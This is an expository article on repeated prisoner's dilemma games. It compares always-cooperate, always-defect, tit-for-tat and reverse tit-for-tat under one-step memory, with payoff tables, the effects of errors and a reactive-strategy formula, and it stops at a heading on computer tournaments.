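# Tit-for-tat, always-cooperate, always-defect and reverse tit-for-tat: repeated games with one-step memory

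## How seeing only the opponent's last move leaves four strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use the game as a simple model of situations in which people would gain by working together but each has a personal incentive not to.

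Players who meet only once do best to defect. When the same two players meet repeatedly, they can base each move on what happened before, so defecting today may lead to a worse result tomorrow. How much a player can use the past depends on how much of it they see, and the smallest useful memory is the opponent's last move. A player who sees only that move and follows a fixed rule has exactly four options: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's move (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite (reverse tit-for-tat).

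Tit-for-tat is probably the most famous strategy in game theory. Reverse tit-for-tat is obscure enough to go by four different names, and modellers often omit it, although it fits the limit on memory as well as the other three do. So for any result about these strategies, it matters both which one does well under the study's conditions and whether adding or removing reverse tit-for-tat would change the result.

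### The game and its payoffs

Four letters stand for the four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each of two players who cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each of two who defect, and S, the sucker's payoff, to a player who cooperates with a defector. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
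|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous. Much of the literature has kept them, as Molnar, Hammond and Fu note in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023).

Any other four numbers will do as long as they meet two conditions. One is T > R > P > S. Defecting then pays more against a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and more against a defector (1 rather than 0), and yet both players prefer 3 each to 1 each. The other is 2R > T + S, which stops the pair from doing better by taking turns. Two players who alternate, one defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 a round, short of the 3 that steady cooperation brings. (Not everyone insists on this. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution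 drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, includes prisoner's dilemmas in which turn-taking is the most profitable thing a pair can do.)

Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. When the game is played only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

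Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c; a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, give the payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. This version is convenient because each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on their own move and a part that depends only on the other's. A player's total therefore depends on how often each player cooperated, but not on which rounds they both cooperated in.

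Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not have this property. Cooperating earns 5 − 3 = 2 points fewer than defecting against a cooperator, but only 1 − 0 = 1 point fewer against a defector. A theorem about the donation game may therefore not hold for these payoffs, so it matters which ones a study used. Changing the 5 to a 4 restores the property, because 4, 3, 1 and 0 are the payoffs of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every round.

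### Repetition, and what a strategy is

In the repeated game, the same two players play this game round after round. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, point out that δ can equally be a discount factor. A player who is certain of the next round but values it at δ times the present one calculates the same expected payoff as a player who values both rounds equally but reaches the next only with probability δ. The nth round takes place with probability δⁿ⁻¹, and the average game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is ten rounds at δ = 0.9. Many theorists instead assume the game never ends and compare average payoffs per round.

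Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, define a strategy as a rule that determines a player's action for every possible history of play. A strategy forms a symmetric Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to itself, so that in a population where everyone uses it, nobody gains by switching to any other rule, however elaborate.

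A fixed plan specifies whether to cooperate or defect after every possible history. There is one history before round one, the empty one. There are four before round two, because round one can end in four ways, and sixteen before round three. A fixed plan for three rounds therefore consists of 21 choices, so there are 2²¹ such plans, a little over two million.

Limiting players' memory is partly a way to simplify the mathematics, but it is also somewhat realistic. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which people had trouble remembering their partners' past decisions, especially with several partners or several rounds to keep track of, and others in which simple rules based on the last interaction described most people's play well. If a player can remember only one move, the opponent's is the natural choice,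 because so much of a player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma depends on it.

### Counting the rules

Suppose that before each move a player sees only whether the opponent cooperated or defected last time. A strategy must then specify one move to make after cooperation and one to make after defection. Each of these can be either cooperate or defect, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible strategies.

A player who sees only the opponent's last move needs one response to cooperation and one to defection, so there are only four possible strategies. Always-cooperate (ALLC) cooperates in both cases, and always-defect (ALLD) defects in both. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, and reverse tit-for-tat does the opposite. The player can't follow rules such as "forgive the first defection" or "defect every tenth round", because they require counting defections or rounds.

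In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper for the AAAI 2020 artificial intelligence conference, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) built learning agents that see one past action of the agent they are about to play. They chose a memory of one action to make the results easy to interpret, but it rules out all but four strategies: "we limit the space of strategies agents can learn to four strategies".

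The same reasoning works for any amount of memory. If a player can tell k situations apart, there are 2ᵏ fixed rules, one for every way of assigning a move to each situation. The number of situations doubles with each extra move in memory, and the number of rules squares:

| What the player sees | Situations | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| The opponent's last move | 2 | 4 |
| The opponent's last two moves | 4 | 16 |
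| Both players' last moves | 4 | 16 |
| Both players' last two moves | 16 | 65,536 |

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, give the number of rules available to a player who remembers both sides' last m moves as 2 to the power 2²ᵐ, which is 16 for m = 1 and 65,536 for m = 2. A researcher can work out every pairing of the four rules that use only the opponent's last move by hand, and can still draw a diagram of which rule beats which when there are sixteen. For the 65,536 rules, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) looks for general properties rather than examining each rule, while Yi and colleagues checked the whole set by computer and kept the few that met their criteria.

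The count of four strategies does not depend on the payoffs, so it includes reverse tit-for-tat even though that strategy looks perverse in the prisoner's dilemma. Baek and colleagues call it "somewhat paradoxical", and Molnar and colleagues describe its behaviour as "preying on the kind, and capitulating to the cruel". It makes more sense in some other games with two players and two moves. In the snowdrift game, where T > R > S > P, the worst result is for both to defect, and Nowak observes that a player does best in any one round by doing the opposite of what the other does. In the stag hunt, a player does best by doing the same as the other. For a player who expects the opponent to repeat their last move, reverse tit-for-tat is therefore the sensible rule in a snowdrift game, and tit-for-tat is the sensible rule in a stag hunt. Leaving reverse tit-for-tat out of a model is a judgement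 about the prisoner's dilemma, possibly a sound one, and does not follow from the limit on memory.

### The first move, and the names of reverse tit-for-tat

A rule for responding to the opponent's last move doesn't determine the first move, because there is nothing yet to respond to. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011) therefore describes a strategy of this kind with three bits, one for the opening move and two for the responses to the opponent's last move. This gives 2³ = 8 fully specified strategies, two for each of the four rules.

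Tit-for-tat normally opens with cooperation. Anatol Rapoport's entry in Axelrod's tournament did so, though *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) leaves the opening free in its own definition. The version that opens with defection has a separate name, suspicious tit-for-tat. For reverse tit-for-tat the names are less orderly. Axelrod, a library of strategies written in Python, has two entries for it. One is Bully, with "Reverse Tit For Tat" as an alternative name from a 1992 paper by Nachbar, and it opens with defection. The other is Anti Tit For Tat, alias Psycho, and it opens with cooperation. With the library's names in the bottom row, the eight strategies are:

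| Rule | Opening with cooperation | Opening with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after either move | ALLC | One defection, then cooperation for good |
| Defect after either move | One cooperation, then defection for good | ALLD |
| Copy the last move | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
| Do the opposite of the last move | Anti Tit For Tat, Psycho | Bully, Reverse Tit For Tat |

The name "Bully" is fairly dependable. Molnar and colleagues write a strategy as three numbers, the chances of cooperating in the first round, after the opponent cooperates, and after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0) and the Bully is (0, 0, 1), so they are opposites in every position, including the opening move. The name "Psycho" also appears in *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014), which catalogues strategies by pictures of their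 behaviour. It finds that the pictures for Psycho and tit-for-tat are roughly reverses of each other. The name "Anti-tit-for-tat" needs care because sources treat its opening move differently. In the library it opens with cooperation, Patra and colleagues assume in an appendix on the usual first moves that it opens with defection, and Yi and colleagues do not specify the opening.

How much the opening move matters depends on whether players make mistakes. Without mistakes, it can determine the rest of the game. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation cooperate forever, and two who both open with defection never cooperate. Two reverse tit-for-tat players who open with the same move alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but if they open differently, one defects and the other cooperates for the rest of the game. *Statistical Mechanics of Two-player Iterated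 Games* lists all 64 combinations of two players' rules and opening moves and finds only seven different long-run states among them.

An implementation error is a slip in which a player intends one move and makes the other. Yi and colleagues explain how slips reduce the effect of the opening moves. Without slips, two fixed rules fall into a repeating loop, and where several loops are possible, the first moves determine which one. If each intended move fails with a small probability e, a slip knocks the players out of their loop after about 1/e rounds, and over a long enough game they visit every loop in proportions that don't depend on the first moves. With one slip in a hundred moves, the first round has almost no effect on a game of ten thousand rounds. Many papers therefore define a strategy by its two answers and never mention the opening. This shortcut is reasonable for long games with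 errors, but poor for a game of five rounds or for players who never slip.

### The corners of a square

Each of the four rules fixes the player's response to the opponent's last move. A player could instead cooperate with probability p after the opponent cooperated and probability q after the opponent defected. Game theorists call any such pair (p, q) a reactive strategy. Since p and q each lie between 0 and 1, the reactive strategies fill a square, and LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, put the four fixed rules at its corners. ALLD is (0, 0) and ALLC is (1, 1). Tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and reverse tit-for-tat is (0, 1), so these two are diagonally opposite.

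Every other point in the square involves chance. At the centre, (½, ½), the player tosses a coin each round. Generous tit-for-tat, (1, q), lies on the edge between tit-for-tat and ALLC. It always repays cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. How forgiving it should be depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* sets q at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, those are 1/3 and 1/2, so the player forgives one defection in three. In the donation game both expressions equal 1 − c/b.

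Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe the degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, as how much more likely a player is to cooperate after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat has the largest possible value, r = 1, and reverse tit-for-tat has the smallest, r = −1. ALLC and ALLD both have r = 0 because they ignore the opponent.

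To see why this difference is useful, suppose that the opponent cooperates in a share x of all rounds. The player then cooperates with chance p after those rounds and with chance q after the others, which comes to

xp + (1 − x)q = q + rx.

So r is how much the player's rate of cooperation changes for each unit of change in the opponent's. If the opponent goes from never cooperating to always cooperating, the player's rate changes by r. A tit-for-tat player also goes from never cooperating to always cooperating, while an ALLC or ALLD player doesn't change. For reverse tit-for-tat, r is negative, so an opponent who cooperates more gets less cooperation back.

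ALLC and ALLD have the same r, so LaPorte and Nowak add a second number, x, the long-run rate at which a strategy cooperates with a copy of itself. Solving x = q + rx gives x = q/(1 − r), which is 1 for ALLC, 0 for ALLD and ½ for reverse tit-for-tat. For tit-for-tat the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, because without errors the rate depends on the two copies' opening moves.

A player who means to follow tit-for-tat but makes the wrong move with probability ε in fact plays (1 − ε, ε). Errors move the other three corners of the square inwards in the same way. Wolfe and Plotkin use this slightly smaller square, in which p and q run from ε to 1 − ε. With one error in a hundred moves, tit-for-tat becomes (0.99, 0.01), and its degree of reciprocity falls from 1 to 0.98.

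### Reactive strategies and memory-one strategies

"One-step memory" can mean remembering only the opponent's last move, as a reactive player does, or the whole last round, including one's own move, as a memory-one player does. A memory-one player can face four situations, so its strategy needs four probabilities of cooperating. These are usually listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the player's own move comes first. If the player always responds the same way to each situation, there are sixteen possible rules, as the table of counts shows.

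In a reactive strategy, the player's own last move makes no difference, so the player responds the same way after CC as after DC, and the same way after CD as after DD. In this longer notation, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and reverse tit-for-tat is (0, 1, 0, 1). The other twelve of the sixteen rules, including two famous ones, also depend on the player's own last move.

Win-stay-lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, is (1, 0, 0, 1). The player repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). Suppose the opponent has just cooperated. A player who also cooperated got R and cooperates again, while a player who defected got T and defects again. A reactive player sees only the opponent's move, so it has to respond the same way in both cases, and no choice of p and q can produce win-stay-lose-shift.

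Grim trigger is also impossible for a player who sees only the opponent's last move, but for a different reason. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. This takes only one round of memory, because the player can follow the rule (1, 0, 0, 0), which is to cooperate only if both players cooperated last time. After the opponent's first defection, the player defects too, and then keeps defecting because their own last move was a defection, even if the opponent has been cooperating for a hundred rounds. A reactive player can't see their own last move, so once the opponent cooperates again, they have no record of the earlier defection. The nearest they can come to grim trigger is tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does.

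Of the sixteen memory-one rules, ten depend on both players' last moves. Two ignore the past (always-cooperate and always-defect), two depend only on the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat and its reverse), and two depend only on the player's own last move (repeating it or switching).

Authors label these classes differently. Molnar and colleagues use the term "reactive memory one" strategies. Nowak calls reactive strategies "memory-1/2", as do Baek and colleagues, because they use half of the last round. Glynatsi and colleagues count ALLC and ALLD as memory-0. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) takes this furthest by counting memory of each player's moves separately and classifying each strategy by the memory it actually uses. By that standard, tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat have a one-move memory, and ALLC and ALLD have none.

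### What a learning agent can end up with

The strategies that Anastassacos and colleagues say agents "can learn" are limited partly by what the agents see and partly by how they choose. The agents use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. Each agent estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. It has two actions and sees two situations, since its opponent's last move was either cooperation or defection, so it keeps four estimates. To use invented numbers, an agent might value cooperating at 7.1 and defecting at 6.4 after the opponent cooperates, and cooperating at 2.0 and defecting at 2.9 after the opponent defects. It picks the action with the higher value in each case, so it copies the opponent's last move, which is tit-for-tat. Other estimates could produce any of the other three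 strategies. Unless two estimates are exactly tied, one action always has the higher value, so the agent never settles on cooperating, say, a third of the time.

In fact the agent is at a corner all through training, not just at the end. As the estimates change it stays put until two of them cross, and then it jumps to a neighbouring corner. A bigger network does not help. Anastassacos and colleagues tried networks with up to 256 hidden units, but a network that only ever receives two different inputs can only give two different answers. (Each agent also has a separate network for choosing partners, with much more to look at, and the count of four does not apply to it.)

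To keep exploring, however, the agents ignore their estimates in 5% of moves and pick at random. Half of those random picks agree with the estimates anyway, so the agents depart from their rules in 2.5% of moves. An agent that has learned tit-for-tat therefore plays (0.975, 0.025), the corner of a slightly smaller square, as if it made implementation errors at that rate.

A learner that adjusts the probabilities themselves is not limited to these four strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents see the same single move, but each stores p and q. At every step, an agent shifts both slightly in the direction that would raise its payoff most, perhaps moving p from 0.60 to 0.62 and q from 0.30 to 0.27. It can stop at a corner of the square, on an edge or in the interior, wherever small changes no longer raise its payoff. In the simulations where cooperation won, with a cost of half the benefit, the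 agents settled close to (1, ½). This strategy is generous tit-for-tat. It lies halfway along an edge, where a Q-learner that always takes the higher-valued action could not stay.

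## How the four strategies play against each other

Four strategies make ten pairings, counting each strategy against a copy of itself. A round can end in only four ways, so unless a player makes a mistake, any pair must be in a repeating loop by the fifth round. The average payoff in a long game is then the average over that loop.

### The ten pairings without mistakes

In three of the pairings, neither player reacts to the other's moves. Two ALLC players earn 3 each per round, and two ALLD players earn 1 each. When ALLC meets ALLD, ALLC earns 0 per round and ALLD earns 5.

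Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so against ALLC or another tit-for-tat player, both players always cooperate and earn 3 a round. An observer of these games could not tell tit-for-tat from ALLC. Against ALLD, the tit-for-tat player loses the first round by 0 to 5 and defects from then on, so both earn 1 in every later round. The opening loss does not affect the long-run average, but it matters in a short game. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the tit-for-tat player averages 0.9 a round and the ALLD player 1.4.

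A player using reverse tit-for-tat defects after each of ALLC's cooperations and earns the highest payoff, 5 a round to ALLC's 0. Against ALLD, the same player cooperates after every defection and earns the lowest, 0 a round to ALLD's 5.

When tit-for-tat meets reverse tit-for-tat, one player keeps matching the other's last move while the other keeps doing the opposite, and they chase each other round a loop of four rounds:

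| Round | Tit-for-tat | Reverse tit-for-tat | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |

In round 5 both cooperate again and the loop restarts. Each player scores 9 points in four rounds, an average of 2.25 per round. The loop passes through all four possible outcomes, so different opening moves would only change where the players enter it.

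The tenth pairing, reverse tit-for-tat against itself, is the only one in which the opening moves of reverse tit-for-tat have a lasting effect. If both players open with the same move, they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average (3 + 1)/2 = 2 a round. If they open differently, the player who opened with defection earns 5 every round and the other earns 0.

The table gives the long-run average per round to the player named on the left, taking two reverse tit-for-tat players to open alike:

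| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against tit-for-tat | Against reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat earns the same as its opponent in all four of its pairings. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that a tit-for-tat player can never finish a game with more points than the other player. ALLD never earns less than its opponent and twice earns 5 points more. That makes it the obvious choice for beating an opponent, but the aim is to collect points, and two ALLD players collect very few from each other.

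### Averaging over an even mix

Suppose a player is equally likely to meet each of the four strategies, including their own. Averaging each row gives the middle column below. The right-hand column repeats the calculation without reverse tit-for-tat, so each of the other three strategies makes up a third of the opponents.

| Player | All four strategies | Without reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
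| **ALLD** | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 2.31 | – |
| **ALLC** | 1.50 | 2.00 |

ALLD wins easily when all four strategies are present, but only ties with tit-for-tat when reverse tit-for-tat is removed. This is because ALLD gets 5 of the 12 points from its four pairings against reverse tit-for-tat, as many as it gets against ALLC. Tit-for-tat scores 2.25 against reverse tit-for-tat, close to its average against the other three, so including reverse tit-for-tat hardly changes its average. ALLC scores nothing against reverse tit-for-tat, which lowers its average by half a point.

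Neither tie is robust. The tie between ALLD and tit-for-tat holds only in the limit of very long games, because in any shorter game ALLD's first-round gain still raises its average. Without reverse tit-for-tat in the mix, ALLD leads by 5(1 − δ)/3, or 0.17 points a round at δ = 0.9. The tie between tit-for-tat and its reverse depends on the assumption that two reverse tit-for-tat players open with the same move. If each tosses a coin for the opening move, half of their games are one-sided, with the two players averaging 2.5. Reverse tit-for-tat's average against itself then rises from 2 to 2.25, and its average over the mix to 2.38, a little ahead of tit-for-tat.

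### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

Implementation errors change these outcomes, mostly to tit-for-tat's disadvantage. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, have been cooperating, and Ann defects by mistake. In the next round Bob defects and Ann cooperates, because each copies the other's last move. In the round after that, Ann defects and Bob cooperates. They keep taking turns to retaliate, and nothing in their rules can stop it. Baek and colleagues call such episodes "long and costly vendettas".

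During the vendetta, each player averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points a round, only slightly less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating. The next mistake can lower their scores further. In each round of the vendetta, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. But if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting, at 1 point each a round, until another mistake sets them alternating again.

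The two kinds of slip are equally likely, so a vendetta is as likely to end in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. Over a long game the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter of it defecting:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013), in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*, calculated the long-run outcomes for every pairing of the sixteen fixed memory-one rules, with a small chance of error on each move. When two tit-for-tat players meet, all four outcomes of a round occur equally often, so they earn the same on average as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins.

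Making errors rarer does not help in the long run, because errors end vendettas as well as start them. Players who err once in a million moves eventually get the same 2.25 as players who err once in a hundred, but they take far longer to get there. If each player errs in one move in a hundred, a pair makes its first error after about fifty rounds on average, and roughly four out of five ten-round games contain no errors. So 2.25 is the right figure for games that are long compared with the gap between errors, but it is much too low for short games, where something near 3 is better.

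A tit-for-tat player is harmed equally by misreading the opponent's move and by making the wrong move itself. El Seidy and colleagues show that both errors change the player's chances of cooperating in exactly the same way. ALLC and ALLD players ignore the opponent's move, so misreading it does not affect their play.

A tit-for-tat player does not have this problem against ALLC. If the ALLC player defects by mistake, the tit-for-tat player retaliates once, the ALLC player keeps cooperating, and mutual cooperation resumes. With one error in a hundred moves, tit-for-tat averages 3.01 in this pairing and ALLC averages 2.96. Errors therefore hurt tit-for-tat when the other player also retaliates, especially when that player is using tit-for-tat too. Generous tit-for-tat avoids the problem by randomly forgiving some defections, and deterministic rules that also use the player's own past moves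 can avoid it too.

Errors actually improve reverse tit-for-tat's results against itself. Each slip knocks two such players out of their alternation and into one-sided exploitation, or back again. They spend half of a long game in each, with neither player favoured as exploiter, and ½ × 2 + ½ × 2.5 comes to 2.25 as well. In a game between tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat, a slip only moves the players to another point on the same four-round loop, so their average stays put. With very rare errors the full table, along with its averages over an even mix, is:

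| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against tit-for-tat | Against reverse tit-for-tat | Average over all four | Average without reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| **ALLD** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.38 | – |

Only two of the sixteen entries have changed, but ALLD now leads whether or not reverse tit-for-tat is included. Tit-for-tat has also fallen behind reverse tit-for-tat, which scores 2 points more than tit-for-tat against ALLC and only 1 point less against ALLD. The two now do equally well against each other and against copies of themselves.

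### A formula for any two reactive strategies

For players who cooperate with some probability between 0 and 1, listing moves no longer works, but in the donation game there is a short formula. Call the players 1 and 2, with strategies (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂) and degrees of reciprocity r₁ = p₁ − q₁ and r₂ = p₂ − q₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which each cooperates in the long run. Each player's rate of cooperation depends on the other's in the way already described, so

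x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

These are two equations with two unknowns. Substituting each into the other gives

x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

Player 1 receives b whenever player 2 cooperates and pays c whenever player 1 does, so player 1's average payoff is π = bx₂ − cx₁. Written out in full, as Wolfe and Plotkin give it, this is

π = [b(q₂ + r₂q₁) − c(q₁ + r₁q₂)] / (1 − r₁r₂).

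The part multiplied by b describes player 2's cooperation. In it, q₂ is how often player 2 would cooperate with someone who never cooperates, and r₂q₁ is player 2's response to the cooperation that player 1 offers even after a defection. The part multiplied by c describes player 1's cooperation in the same way. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for each player responding to the other's responses, and so on. If r₁r₂ were exactly 1, as it is for two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes, the effects of these responses would never fade and the formula would be undefined, but any chance of error, however small, brings r₁r₂ below 1.

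For example, if b = 3, c = 1 and players make one error in a hundred moves, a tit-for-tat player is at (0.99, 0.01) and an ALLC player at (0.99, 0.99), so r₁ = 0.98 and r₂ = 0. The ALLC player cooperates in 99% of rounds and the tit-for-tat player in 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99, or about 98%. Tit-for-tat therefore earns 3 × 0.99 − 0.98 = 1.99. The ALLC player earns slightly less, 3 × 0.98 − 0.99 = 1.95, because both players slip equally often but the tit-for-tat player also retaliates.

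The formula does not apply to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The rates x₁ and x₂ are still correct, but they are not enough to calculate the payoffs.

### When cooperating more pays

Replacing x₂ by q₂ + r₂x₁ in π = bx₂ − cx₁ puts player 1's payoff in a more useful form:

π = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1 has no influence over q₂ or r₂, which belong to the opponent. All that player 1 can change is x₁, and the payoff rises or falls with x₁ in a straight line. Each extra unit of cooperation costs c and brings back r₂ units of cooperation from the opponent, worth br₂. Cooperating more therefore pays if br₂ is greater than c, which is to say if

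r₂ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Against an opponent at (0.9, 0.3), whose degree of reciprocity is 0.6, another unit of cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and returns 1.8. Against one at (0.6, 0.4), whose degree of reciprocity is 0.2, it returns only 0.6 for the same loss. The second opponent is quicker to forgive, but that doesn't matter here because player 1 benefits from a high q₂ with or without cooperating. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends only on how much it changes the opponent's behaviour.

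The formula also says how much to cooperate. Since the payoff follows a straight line, the best reply to a given opponent is to cooperate as much as possible if r₂ is above c/b, and as little as possible if it is below. Applied to the four corners of the square, with rare errors:

| Opponent | Opponent's degree of reciprocity | Return on one unit of cooperation, before its cost c | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
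| **Tit-for-tat** | Just under 1 | Almost b | ALLC |
| **ALLC** | 0 | 0 | ALLD |
| **ALLD** | 0 | 0 | ALLD |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | Just above −1 | Almost −b | ALLD |

Tit-for-tat is the only one of the four strategies that rewards cooperation, and the best reply to it is to cooperate always. Copying it is worse, because two tit-for-tat players fall into repeated retaliation. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares all sixteen fixed memory-one rules and finds the same results for the first three rows, so also seeing one's own last move would not help against those opponents. Cooperating with reverse tit-for-tat is worse than cooperating with an unresponsive player, because the cooperator loses c and also misses a benefit of nearly b that defecting would have brought.

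On the square of reactive strategies, the opponents worth cooperating with fill a triangle in the tit-for-tat corner, which LaPorte and Nowak call the cooperative region. The triangle covers (1 − c/b)²/2 of the square, or about 28% when the cost c is a quarter of the benefit b. It shrinks towards tit-for-tat as the cost rises relative to the benefit. Reverse tit-for-tat is in the diagonally opposite corner, the farthest point from the triangle.

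Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1 − c/b lies on the edge of the triangle, since its degree of reciprocity is 1 − (1 − c/b) = c/b. The second term of the payoff then vanishes, and the opponent gets bq₂ = b − c, the reward for full mutual cooperation, no matter how they play. If the strategy were any more forgiving, defecting against it would give a higher payoff than cooperating.

### Reciprocity in the even mix

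The same reasoning explains why reverse tit-for-tat makes such a difference to the averages. Take the donation game with rare errors and an even mix of all four strategies. An ALLC player meets cooperation from ALLC and tit-for-tat, which is half of the opponents. An ALLD player also meets it from half of them, ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat players always meet it from ALLC, never from ALLD, and half of the time from the other two, which again comes to a half. Everyone receives b/2, then, and the players differ only in what they pay. ALLD pays nothing, tit-for-tat and its reverse pay c/2, and ALLC pays c. However cheap cooperation is, ALLD comes first and ALLC last. (Baek and colleagues find the same order in a model of evolution in which payoffs have only a slight effect on which strategies spread.)

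Without reverse tit-for-tat, cooperation does buy something. An ALLC player now meets cooperation two thirds of the time, a tit-for-tat player half of the time and an ALLD player one third of the time. Their payoffs are 2b/3 − c, (b − c)/2 and b/3. If c/b is below 1/3, ALLC comes first and ALLD last, and if it is above 1/3 the order is reversed. The threshold is no accident: the three strategies have degrees of reciprocity of 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. Adding reverse tit-for-tat, with its −1, brings the average down to 0, and no positive cost can be below that. With b = 5 and c = 1, the whole ranking turns over:

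| Player | All four strategies | Without reverse tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 2.00 | – |
| **ALLC** | 1.50 | 2.33 |

In this case, adding reverse tit-for-tat to the model moves ALLD from last place to first. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the effect is smaller, because players give up enough by cooperating that ALLD leads with or without reverse tit-for-tat once players make errors.

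### The mix of opponents is an assumption

An even mix is convenient, but there is no particular reason to expect one. Return to the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let a, t and v be the shares of ALLC, tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat among the opponents, with ALLD making up the rest. Without errors, comparing the two rows of the payoff table shows that tit-for-tat earns more than ALLD if

t > a + 1.375v.

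ALLD's own share drops out, since both strategies earn 1 against it. What helps tit-for-tat is meeting other tit-for-tat players, and what helps ALLD is meeting people it can exploit, with a reverse tit-for-tat player worth rather more to it in this comparison than an ALLC player. With rare errors, tit-for-tat needs a larger following:

t > 1.6a + 2.2v.

Small changes in the mix of opponents can decide whether tit-for-tat or ALLD scores higher. Suppose 40% of opponents play tit-for-tat, 30% ALLD, 20% ALLC and 10% reverse tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat outscores ALLD by 2.33 to 2.20 without errors, but rare errors put ALLD ahead by 2.20 to 2.03. If the 10% who play reverse tit-for-tat switch to ALLD, tit-for-tat leads again by 1.90 to 1.80 with the same rare errors, even though its opponents are now less cooperative overall.

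The payoff table shows what each strategy earns against each of the others, but not how often they meet. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* makes this point about tournaments, where a program's success depends on its competitors as well as its own qualities. In a tournament, the entrants determine each strategy's share of the field. In an evolutionary model, the shares change with the payoffs because successful strategies spread, and a strategy that exploits ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat players may run out of them. Where players can choose their partners, an ALLD player may find nobody willing to play.

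## Evidence from computer tournaments

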